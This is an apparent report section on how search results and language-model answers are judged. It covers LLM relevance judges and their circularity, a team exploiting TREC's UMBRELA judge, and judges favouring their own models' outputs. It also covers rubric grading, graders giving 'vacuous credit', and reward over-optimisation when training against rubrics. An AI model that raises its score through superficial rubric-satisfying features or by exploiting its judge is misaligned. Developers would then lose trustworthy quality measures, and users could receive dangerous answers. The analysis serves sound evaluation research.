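| Filtered passages | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Filtered passages with grades shown | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

A tau of 0.890 is close to what researchers have found when one human assessor replaces another. On a single query, however, the model's judgments poorly predicted which system did better. Its errors partly cancelled out over 27 queries, as human raters' errors do.

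Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that automatic judgments could replace manual ones for ranking systems in evaluations like TREC's, and that adding people brought no obvious benefit. The first conclusion has reasonable support, at least for telling strong systems from weak ones. The second has much less, because these figures measure how closely people agreed with the model, not whether its help improved their judgments. People judged each query under only one procedure, so the study couldn't compare assisted and unassisted judgments of the same passages. Filtering reduced assessors' reading by about 40 percent, but it also prevented them from restoring a good passage that the model had wrongly rejected.

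When UMBRELA and human assessors disagreed, UMBRELA usually gave the higher grade. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that unaided assessors placed one grade lower, while both gave the top grade to 263. For a query about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the assessor rejected the passage. For a query about cancer on "the east coast", however, an assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European descent. UMBRELA rejected it, and the researchers agreed with UMBRELA.

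Language-model judges can be stricter than human assessors. In the older TREC collection, GPT-4 rated 44 percent of documents not relevant, while the assessors had rejected 33 percent. A company therefore has to measure the error for its own model, prompt and documents, rather than subtract a standard amount to correct for leniency.

### When the judge is also a search engine

Two months before the TREC comparison appeared, one of its co-authors, Ian Soboroff of NIST, argued against automatic judgments in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024), which he wrote in a personal capacity. He points out that ranking software and a judge do the same job, since both predict which documents are relevant. If a model were an excellent judge, a company could use it as the search engine. An evaluation that used the model as the judge would then measure how closely other systems resemble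 it.

Suppose ten documents are relevant to a query, and a language model judge accepts eight of them plus two irrelevant ones. A perfect search engine returns the ten relevant documents and scores 8 out of 10. A search engine that copies the judge returns the ten documents the judge accepted and scores 10. The judge therefore sets a ceiling, and a system that surpasses it loses points where it correctly disagrees with the judge. Human judgments set a ceiling too, as Soboroff acknowledges, but search engines are supposed to satisfy people, so human judgment is at least the right kind of standard.

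Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023), in *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, had already called this problem circularity and considered two replies: the judge may be too expensive to run on every search, or it may have information that the ranking software lacks. They found neither fully convincing. A search engine can use an expensive model to reorder only the first few results, and a company that can collect the extra information automatically can also give it to the search engine. If people have to supply that information, they are still doing part of the judging.

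A company can also train a cheap ranking model on labels from an expensive language model judge, as Microsoft did. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking model could learn the judge's quirks, but they answer that the judge agrees with real searchers more often than human raters do. That is a good answer as long as Microsoft keeps collecting fresh labels from searchers to check the judge against. A test collection that has only the judge's labels lacks that check.

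*LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) describes an attempt to exploit UMBRELA, the TREC judge. A team from the University of Waterloo combined the top results of 15 searches, had GPT-4o grade them with a published prompt, and submitted them roughly in order of grade. The submission ranked fifth under UMBRELA's judgments and 28th under human ones. The team didn't need the organisers' exact prompt, so keeping it secret would have been a weak defence.

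Clarke and Dietz also looked more closely at the tau of 0.89. When they kept only the 20 best systems, it fell to 0.51, which means that about a quarter of the pairs changed order. They then simulated what would happen if every team used UMBRELA's grades to reorder its results before submitting them:

| Systems compared | Tau, original submissions | Tau, after reordering by UMBRELA |
|---|---|---|
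| Best 60 | about 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Best 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Best 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Best 5 | not given | −0.40 |

Some of this decline would probably have happened with a second group of human judges too, since the best systems have similar scores and people had judged only 27 queries. NIST couldn't afford to have two people judge the same queries, so nobody knows how much of the decline this explains. The striking result for the best five systems is based on only ten pairs of systems, seven of which were reversed.

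The scores are stronger evidence of circularity. After the reordering, twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA as the judge, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human judges. Reordering had also consistently improved the systems' scores from human judges, so UMBRELA was a good ranking tool. Developers would therefore want to build it into their systems, which would ruin it as a measure of those systems.

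### Do judges favour systems like themselves?

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, tested this directly at Google DeepMind. They had Google's Gemini models judge rankings from two TREC collections. Some rankings came from language models, and others were artificial ones that the researchers had built from the human judgments, either in perfect order or with deliberate mistakes. These are some of the nDCG@10 scores for the 2019 collection:

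| Ranking | Human judges | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5 (a trained language model) | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Perfect order according to the human judges | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The Gemini judge scored the rankings from both language models above the perfect ranking, which Balog and colleagues call a clear and substantial bias. But the perfect ranking was built from the human judges' own labels, so they were bound to prefer it. Any other judge who disagreed with those labels, including another person, would have scored it lower. To separate bias from ordinary disagreement, the researchers would have needed a second group of people to judge the same rankings.

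BM25 offers a fairer comparison because nobody built it from the answers. Gemini 1.5 Flash beat it by 0.241 according to the human judges and by 0.235 according to the Gemini judge, so the Gemini judge didn't exaggerate the language model's lead over keyword matching. Scores near 1 leave little room for a larger margin, which may hide some bias. Even so, the experiment is better evidence that this judge disagreed with people about the best rankings than that it favoured language models.

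The same researchers looked for a bias towards AI-written text. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the documents in 4,000 query-document pairs and found that the Gemini judge gave the new versions no higher grades overall, even though the judge and the rewriter came from the same model family. This is reassuring about pages that publishers have merely rephrased with AI. Keyword stuffing, an older trick, seems more dangerous. Balog and colleagues cite a study by Alaofi and others in which inserting query words at random could fool most models into accepting irrelevant passages. Human raters who don't know a subject also fall back on matching keywords, so replacing them with a model may not remove that weakness.

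### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft's accuracy figures are for GPT-4, which is now several generations old, and no equally detailed comparison with searchers has appeared for the newest models. Newer tests cover other collections and tasks, and their results vary a great deal:

| Test | What the model judged | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* | TREC 2025 systems that help readers assess news, two tasks | Tau of 0.68 and 0.87 |
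| *MA-Bench* | Plans | Kappa of 0.54 |
| *Blind Men and the Elephant* | Answers to knowledge questions | Kappa of 0.82 to 0.88 |

The first test, in *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026), compared rankings of systems, so its figures aren't comparable with the kappas. The judge had the same rubrics as the human assessors, along with examples they had labelled. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol only had to decide whether an answer contained the right facts. Judging a plan leaves more room for opinion, and the experts in *MA-Bench* agreed with each other even less, with a kappa of 0.43. The task and the rubric probably explain more of the difference between these two results than the choice of model does.

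Language models still tend to overrate the relevance of search results, which is the subject of *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026). The consequences depend on how a company scores its systems. *NormasTCU* (2026) tested LLM judges on a specialised collection in Brazilian Portuguese. It found their labels usable for comparing systems with measures that give more credit for relevant results near the top, but inadequate for measures that count relevant documents in the first ten results. *TRUE* (2025) found a different distortion, with its judge's grades clustered in the middle of the scale.

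Using several models may help less than using several people. Fröbe and colleagues (2025), cited in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (2026), report that language models agree with one another more than with human assessors. Models trained on similar web text can easily share a bias, so agreement among five of them may be weak evidence that a rating is correct.

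### Raters who secretly use AI

Raters can also use language models to do their own work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports for the technology site 404 Media that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for doing this. They review material from ChatGPT, not search results, but like search raters, they work in large numbers, often through outside companies, and can have a chatbot do a tedious task in seconds.

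One contractor told Cox that people were using AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using it and showed Cox what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, said it prohibits the practice and immediately removes anyone it confirms has done it. The contractors' accounts are anonymous and include no overall figures, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

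According to internal instructions, the people who check contractors' work may not use AI-detection software because it is unreliable. They look instead for repetitive words, certain kinds of punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and they must not tell a contractor what made them suspicious. This secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also makes it hard for contractors to answer false accusations. These clues would be even weaker in search rating, where a rater may leave only a slider position and a short comment.

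Ordinary quality checks could make the problem worse. A company that removes raters who miss too many gold labels will keep those who copy their answers from a good model. At Bing, the model was more accurate than the typical rater, so someone who secretly used a similar one might appear to be an excellent rater.

Assessors who secretly use AI also spoil the human ratings that a company uses to check its official judge. Suppose assessors who do their own work agree with the judge 80 percent of the time. If 30 percent of the audit ratings secretly come from the same model and prompt as the judge, and the model always repeats its answers, measured agreement rises to 86 percent, and the judge seems to have improved when it hasn't changed. A company that uses a model openly at least knows which model and prompt produced each label.

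### The work left for people

Someone still has to decide what a good result is and explain it to the judge. *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* found that models judge better when the prompt spells out what the searcher wants, much as non-expert raters judge better when they have an expert's description. Neither people nor models have that description for an ordinary query from a search log, and Thomas and colleagues expect their own labels to be less accurate for such queries.

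People also have to supply the gold labels. For a 2025 TREC track on predicting which language models can answer a question, NIST's assessors were going to grade the models' answers themselves. According to the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Million Large Language Models track* (2026), NIST instead wrote correct answers to 37 of the 50 questions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 compared the models' answers with those. People had less to read, but each mistake in a reference answer could now affect every model's grades. Gold labels also become less useful over time. Microsoft has had to collect harder ones because good judges all do well on the old ones, so engineers can no longer tell which judge is best.

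The third job is auditing, which depends more than the others on people working independently of the model. A company can send these people the cases in which the model is least confident, but they also need a random sample of the rest, since a model can be confident and wrong. Soboroff suggests the reverse, having a model look for an assessor's mistakes. He warns against asking the assessor "Did you mean 'relevant' instead?", because people tend to trust computers too much.

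## Human raters and rubrics for model outputs

Google's search raters now score AI Overviews, which are written by a language model and appear on the same results pages as ordinary links. Google added examples of how to rate them to its guidelines in September 2025, and told Search Engine Land that the update "makes no change to our rating guidance". Raters therefore apply rules that Google wrote for older features, such as weather boxes and short factual answers.

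### How search raters score an AI Overview

Google's general rule for boxes that show content directly on the results page seems to cover AI Overviews. The rater considers whether people would click a link in the box to get what they need. If most wouldn't, the rater scores only the text in the box. If some or many would, the rater also considers the linked pages, and both the text and the pages must be helpful for the box to earn a high rating. In some tasks, the rater scores the box alone and must not open the links.

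Two of the examples read like AI Overviews, though Google doesn't label them that way. In one, a user in Las Vegas asks how much a camel costs. The response is rated Moderately Meets because it is a helpful start but doesn't fully cover what someone there might want to know. In the other, a user in Santa Cruz wants to compare the non-dairy options at two ice cream shops. The response is rated Fails to Meet because it mentions only one sorbet at one of the shops.

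Factual errors are just as damaging. A box with the claim that a man invented stairs in 1948 gets Fails to Meet. So does a box that shows the number of octaves on a piano when the question was about a guitar, even though it links to a good page about pianos. That page gets a Page Quality rating between Medium+ and High, because this rating always applies to the linked page.

The Needs Met criteria therefore still work for an AI Overview. Raters can ask what the person wanted, whether the answer is complete and whether it is accurate. The Page Quality criteria, such as effort, reputation and E-E-A-T, apply only to the linked pages. A linked page's quality is weak evidence of the overview's quality, because an overview can misstate an excellent source. Google requires an informational result to be accurate before raters can give it Highly Meets, but its examples of checking accuracy usually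 involve a single fact, such as an airline's phone number, while an overview may contain a dozen facts.

### What changes without a web page

A chatbot's answer has even less in common with a web page, since it may not link to any sources:

| Step | Web page | Chatbot's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the request | Guess what many people mean by a few words | Read one person's prompt, sometimes after a long conversation |
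| Research reputation | Look up the site and the author | Nothing useful to look up |
| Check accuracy | Rely partly on the source's reputation | Check each claim |
| Reuse the rating | Possible while the page stays the same | Impossible once the model writes a new answer |
| Observe users | Clicks from many people on the same page | Usually one reader |

People often explain what they want in a long prompt, so raters have less to guess. But a definition such as "what all or almost all users want" doesn't help raters judge a response to a prompt that only one person has ever typed. Real prompts can also be private. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people working for OpenAI read users' ChatGPT conversations to improve its models, and that some contain sensitive personal information. A company can avoid this by making up its prompts, but it then loses a representative sample.

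Researching the source's reputation doesn't help raters tell right answers from wrong ones, because the same model wrote both. Raters have to check the claims themselves. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 98 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, there is a 33 percent chance that at least one is wrong. Checking all 20 at three minutes each would take an hour. If the answer contains one error, a rater who checks five claims at random would have only a 25 percent chance of catching it.

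New versions of the model add to the cost. Google can reuse stored ratings to test a ranking change, but a new model may answer every prompt differently, so its answers need new ratings. Developers can still reuse the rubric. An expert can write down once what a good answer to a prompt contains, and other people or a model can then check new answers against it.

### A rubric for every prompt

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, works this way. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion is worth a positive or negative number of points, and that the grader marks it as met or not met. The grader is OpenAI's model GPT-4.1. An answer's score is its points as a percentage of the maximum.

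These rubrics resemble TREC's narratives more than Google's manual, because a physician who writes for one conversation can name the exact advice an answer should give. For example, a man might write that his father has been sweating and has had an aching jaw for an hour, and ask whether an antacid would help. This rubric and the three answers are invented:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
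|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 10 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | 7 | Met | Met | Met |
| Lists other warning signs | 5 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Explains what to tell the doctor | 5 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Uses plain language | 3 | Met | Met | Met |
| Suggests waiting to see if an antacid helps | −8 | Not met | Not met | Not met |
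| Score | | 67 | 67 | 100 |

Answers A and B get the same score, though only A tells the man to call an ambulance. Answer C gets full marks, and it would still get them if it also recommended a triple dose of the father's blood pressure tablets, because no criterion covers that advice. A physician reading the answer without a rubric would probably notice the advice. Adding a criterion for general accuracy would help only if the grader knew enough medicine to apply it. Such gaps matter more when developers also use the rubric to train a model.

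The points are open to dispute too. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted the criteria by hand, without a transparent reason for ranking one above another. The objection is fair, even though *GAPS* offers a competing method that derives criteria from medical guidelines.

Experts also disagree about what belongs in a rubric. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same business cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and two rubrics for the same case differed by an average of 3.6 criteria in length. Two graders who share a rubric may agree on nearly every criterion, but their agreement does not show whether another expert would have chosen the same criteria.

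### How much physicians disagree

OpenAI also had physicians judge whether answers met some of HealthBench's criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged each case.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of the cases. They marked criteria as met 77 percent of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree on about 35 percent of cases. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.36, which is low for experts answering yes-or-no questions. But the data cover only 34 general criteria that apply to many conversations, and physicians may agree more on criteria that name a specific piece of advice.

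They split on 25.8 percent of cases about emergency referrals, where a wrong answer could be especially harmful. They split most often, 30.0 percent of the time, on whether the model sought missing context.

Auditing individual physicians would hardly reduce disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outlier physicians, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. In their analysis, the physician accounts for 2.4 percent of the variation in judgments and the criterion for 15.8 percent, leaving 81.8 percent unexplained. They conclude that the limit on agreement is largely structural. The 81.8 percent is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it includes real differences in whether answers meet a criterion.

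Their more useful finding is that the odds of physicians disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a prompt lacked context or was ambiguous as when it had no uncertainty. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Physicians seem to fill gaps in a prompt with different assumptions, much as search raters do with a short query. Supplying the missing details should therefore reduce disagreement, but probably not by much, since these gaps explained only about 3 percent of the variation.

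A newer test, HealthBench Professional, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions, again with a physician's rubric for each. *InclusionMed* (2026) uses its length-adjusted score, because the length of an answer can influence an automated grader. A longer answer also has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat physicians on this test even when the physicians had unlimited time and web access, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. If a model gives better answers than most physicians, a rubric written by one physician may penalise good advice that the physician didn't think of or wouldn't have given.

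### Experts comparing finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) uses side-by-side judgments instead. Its 1,320 tasks span 44 occupations and came from professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation were given the request and any reference files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. The main score is how often a model's work beats or ties with a professional's.

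Each comparison took over an hour on average, while assessors can compare two web pages in a few seconds. OpenAI had each model do every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work.

Even with that much time, two experts had an agreement rate of only 71 percent, counting half a point when just one of them called a tie. They judged style and format as well as correctness. When OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its work, mostly for formatting problems, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because an expert might recognise a model by its style, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

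OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. The grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, but less often on work by OpenAI's own capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this drop to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Favouritism may explain only part of it, because experts also agreed less with each other about the more capable models, whose work is harder to distinguish from a professional's.

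OpenAI still recommends human experts for grading GDPval, but they are expensive, which makes substitutes attractive. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, as its main judge. In a check with two other small models, each pair of the three agreed on 72 to 77 percent of verdicts. This shows that the result doesn't depend entirely on one model, but it doesn't show whether a professional would agree with it.

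### Can a model apply an expert's rubric?

Several studies compare model graders with people who used the same criteria. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) had three financial analysts and three models judge 4,052 items about research reports. *BLUEX v2* (2026) tested graders on open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams. *MeditronFO* (2026) used the physicians' HealthBench judgments to check Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, as a grader. The study's measure, macro F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives "met" and "not met" equal weight even if one is rare.

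| Study | Measure | People with people | Model with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FinResearchBench II* | Kappa | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| *BLUEX v2* | Kappa | 0.82 | 0.64–0.69 |
| *MeditronFO* | Macro F1 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

A model can agree with experts more than they agree with each other if it makes fewer random mistakes. If two experts are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82 percent of yes-or-no items. A model that is right 94 percent of the time, with errors independent of theirs, agrees with each of them on about 85 percent. But the same pattern could appear if the model had learned a bias that the experts share, so higher agreement doesn't prove that the model is more accurate.

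The Brazilian test shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because its questions give people less room to disagree. The test is also small, with 200 judgments per grader. The model's main error was leniency, which researchers often find in language models that judge search results.

Changing the grader can change the score even when the answers stay the same. Gemma graded more strictly than GPT-4.1 on HealthBench's general criteria, by 6.4 points in one comparison, but more leniently on the conversation-specific ones. Because no single correction would make the scores comparable, *MeditronFO* compares models only under the same grader. Search companies face the same problem when they revise their guidelines.

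Agreement between graders also depends on the kind of criterion. *HelpBench* (2026), a test of advice on privacy, safety and security, reports a correlation of 0.96 between model and human scores on factual criteria, but 0.78 on how well the answer delivers its advice. The researchers had revised the delivery criteria until the correlation stopped improving, so the correlation might be lower on new questions. *RubricsTree* (2026) broke its health rubric into yes-or-no criteria. Its kappa with medical experts was 0.79, compared with 0.43 for an existing method that gave an overall score. A grader can judge whether an answer mentions a dose more consistently than whether it deserves a 7 or an 8.

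Better wording may have limits, however. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric without using human ratings made model judges agree more with each other, but no more with people. The clearer text apparently helped the models settle on one interpretation, though not necessarily the one people intended. The paper also cites a study in which examples and added context tended to improve agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it.

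A single model's consistency is even weaker evidence that its verdicts are correct. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, a model applied 510 criteria five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2 percent of them, so running it again would correct very few of its mistakes.

### The people who rate Gemini and ChatGPT

OpenAI's raters work through agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). Schwartz (2026) compares them with Google's search raters in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers* and expects all search engines and AI platforms to have such workers. Some OpenAI contractors have lost their jobs for breaking a ban on AI tools that covers even the writing assistant Grammarly, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training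 Work* (2026).

Appen, which has also supplied search raters to Google, and Accenture employed people to review answers from Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini. These workers earned as little as $14 an hour, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, which summarises a 2023 Bloomberg investigation. OSnews's account of the same investigation describes convoluted instructions and deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. Workers without specific expertise assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws. Three minutes might be enough to notice that an answer is confusing, but not to check a dose, its exceptions and its interactions with other drugs.

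GlobalLogic, a Hitachi-owned company, started rating work for Google in 2023 with 25 "super raters". Most of the first recruits were teachers, and others had physics PhDs. The company now has generalists and super raters, including small groups with highly specialised knowledge, according to a Guardian report reproduced in casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025). The same workforce rates both Gemini and AI Overviews, according to mspohr's Slashdot post *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*. AI Overviews are therefore rated by people hired to judge AI as well as by search raters.

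The Guardian spoke to ten current and former GlobalLogic workers. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* summarises their complaints, including tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. One rater had to handle answers about bladder cancer. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that some people who worked for Google through Uber also described sudden changes and a lack of training. Their projects included Magi, Google's effort to add AI replies to search.

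Google also changed what Gemini's raters should do when they don't understand a subject. It had told them to skip tasks that needed expertise they lacked, such as coding or mathematics, Android Authority reported in December 2024. It then required them to rate the parts they understood and note what they didn't know. They could skip a prompt only if a lot of information was missing or if the content was harmful and required special consent, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. Under Google's search guidelines, by contrast, raters should hand back a task if they still can't understand the query after researching it.

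The new instruction may be reasonable, since someone who can't program can still judge whether an answer is readable and follows the user's instructions. The result depends on how Google uses the notes. If it sends the unchecked parts to an expert, it loses little. If it averages the partial rating with the others, a well-written answer with broken code could get a high score.

Google told the Guardian that ratings are one of many measures of its systems and "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". It gave a similar answer about the Gemini instructions. The statement to the Guardian doesn't rule out ratings influencing which version of a model Google releases, and it resembles Google's position that no single search rating changes a page's ranking. GlobalLogic declined to comment, and neither Uber nor Google responded about the Uber contractors. The workers' accounts are consistent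 with one another, but they come from a few people and don't show how often such conditions lead to wrong ratings.

### Averages and rare failures

As in search, independent rating errors largely cancel out when a developer compares two models over many prompts, as long as the errors don't favour either model. If errors typically shift the measured gap between the models by 25 points on one prompt, they typically shift the average gap by about 0.35 points over HealthBench's 5,000 conversations and 1.1 points over HealthBench Professional's 525 cases. The agreement figures above are mostly for single criteria or answers, so they are only indirect evidence that a second group of experts would rank models in the same order.

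A rare, dangerous answer barely changes the average. In GDPval, experts reviewed GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work and rated about 3 percent of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. Since GPT-5 lost roughly six comparisons in ten, that is about 2 percent of its work overall. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the time and money a model saves leave out the cost of such mistakes.

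Rarer failures are harder to detect. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000 prompts, a test with 500 prompts has a 61 percent chance of producing no dangerous answers. If safe answers average 80 points and dangerous ones get zero, these failures lower the model's average by only 0.08 points.

Rater errors also stop cancelling out. In this invented example, raters catch 80 percent of dangerous answers and wrongly flag 1 percent of safe ones:

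| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers rated | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous answers | 10 | 20 |
| Dangerous answers flagged | 8 | 16 |
| Safe answers flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Total flagged | 108 | 116 |

Model B gives twice as many dangerous answers as Model A, but raters flag only 7 percent more of its answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For Model A, they make 100 false alarms and miss two dangerous answers, so the errors don't cancel out. Experts could recheck the 108 flagged answers with little effort, but they wouldn't see the two that raters missed. Developers can also write prompts to provoke dangerous answers. This finds more failures, but doesn't show how often ordinary users would encounter them.

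Majority votes can also miss dangerous answers. If only one of three physicians notices that an answer could kill someone, the other two outvote them. Such a warning should prompt a closer review, even from a single rater, rather than slightly lowering an average score.

Scoring rules can also help. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria per case, gives no credit to answers that cover too few of them. Answer B in the heart attack example would probably still pass, though, because it met four of the five positive criteria. PhysicianBench, a test of AI agents that work with health records, is stricter. According to *InclusionMed*, a run succeeds only if it passes both the automatic checks of the agent's actions and the rubric-based assessment. A similar rule could fail any answer that doesn't tell the man to call an ambulance, but someone has to anticipate each danger and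 write a criterion for it.

Averaging ratings doesn't help when none of the raters can check a claim. Generalists who can't tell whether a drug dose is right have to judge the answer by how plausible and confident it sounds, so they are likely to make the same mistake. Comparing two answers doesn't solve this, since raters may choose the more convincing one. Experts can have the same trouble with long tasks. Professionals took nearly seven hours on average to do one of the 220 GDPval tasks, while graders spent under two hours reviewing a model's version. If an error shows up only when someone repeats the whole calculation, several experts could all miss it and approve the work.

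## Training a model against a rubric

Developers can also use a rubric to train a model. The grader's score becomes a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. Google also trains its ranking models on raters' scores, but those models only rank existing pages. A language model writes the answers that the grader scores, so it has many more ways to raise the score, including some that don't improve the answer.

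### From a rubric to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, worked out a version of the method that the main studies of 2026 build on. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical prompts and, separately, on about as many science prompts. For the medical ones, the procedure was:

1. GPT-4o reads a prompt and a reference answer, and writes 7 to 20 criteria.
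2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the prompt.
3. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, marks each criterion as met or not met for each answer.
4. The criteria an answer meets are added up by weight: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. Dividing by the total weight gives a reward from 0 to 1.
5. An algorithm called GRPO compares each reward with the average for the same prompt. It adjusts the model so that above-average answers become more likely and below-average ones less likely.

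Take the man who asks whether an antacid would help his father's aching jaw. Suppose the model writes only four answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells him to call an ambulance now | 1.0 | Met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| Avoids suggesting that he wait | 0.9 | Met | Met | Met | Not met |
| Explains that this could be a heart attack | 0.7 | Met | Met | Not met | Met |
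| Uses plain language | 0.3 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Advantage | | +1.32 | −0.15 | +0.29 | −1.47 |

The answer's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of 0.69, divided by the standard deviation of the four rewards. Training encourages the answer if the advantage is positive and discourages it if the advantage is negative.

Now suppose Answer 2 says that some symptoms need urgent care, and the grader wrongly counts this as telling the man to call an ambulance. The four advantages become +0.84, +0.84, −0.06 and −1.61. Training now encourages Answer 2 and slightly discourages Answer 3, although Answer 3 is the one that tells him to call.

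Fan and Yoon (2026) call such a mark "vacuous credit" in *MetaRubric* and tested how common it is. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and used GPT-5.5 to delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82 percent of the answers it had credited before, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 70 percent. GPT-5.5 may have left some of the content in, but probably not often enough to explain figures this high.

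The method can still work well. Gunjal and colleagues compared it with training on an overall score from 1 to 10 that the grader gave without a rubric. Their best version scored up to 31 percent higher on HealthBench and 7 percent higher on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The GPQA-Diamond result is more convincing because that test has fixed answers, while the HealthBench scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which had also graded answers during training.

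A fixed list of general criteria, such as whether the answer is concise, did worse than criteria written for each prompt. Who wrote the criteria mattered less. In another experiment, training on physicians' rubrics led to a HealthBench score of 34.8 percent, compared with 35.9 percent for rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers and 32.0 percent for rubrics written without them.

### How training differs from publishing

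Publishers can read Google's rubric but never see a rating, so they change their pages slowly and by guesswork. In model training, every answer gets a score, but the rubric usually isn't part of the model's input. Any feature that tends to go with higher scores becomes more common at the next training step, whether or not anyone meant to reward it.

Search quality ratings affect publishers only through the ranking software, while rubric-based training uses the score to adjust the model directly. If a general criterion such as "well organised" appears in thousands of rubrics, a superficial way of satisfying it raises the score on all those prompts at once. The model can learn to do this without any intention to deceive. Oard's complaint about "teaching to the test" therefore applies more strongly to rubric-based training than it did to Google's ranking software.

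### The over-optimisation law

Researchers had measured the harm from too much optimisation before rubric-based rewards became common. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which learn from people's side-by-side choices to predict which answer people would prefer. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained smaller reward models to predict its choices, using up to 90,000 comparisons.

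The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n selection: the language model writes *n* answers, and the one with the highest score wins. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of the selection by its KL divergence, which is zero if the winning answers are distributed like the model's ordinary ones and grows as the two distributions move apart. For best-of-n, it equals ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality over the starting model is

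gain = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here *a* is the rate of improvement at the start and *b* determines how quickly it wears off. Quality peaks at *d* = *a*/2*b* and is back to its starting level at *d* = *a*/*b*. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1:

| *d* | 0 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true quality | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 0 | −2.4 |

The small reward model's score keeps rising all the way, so it gives no sign that quality has peaked.

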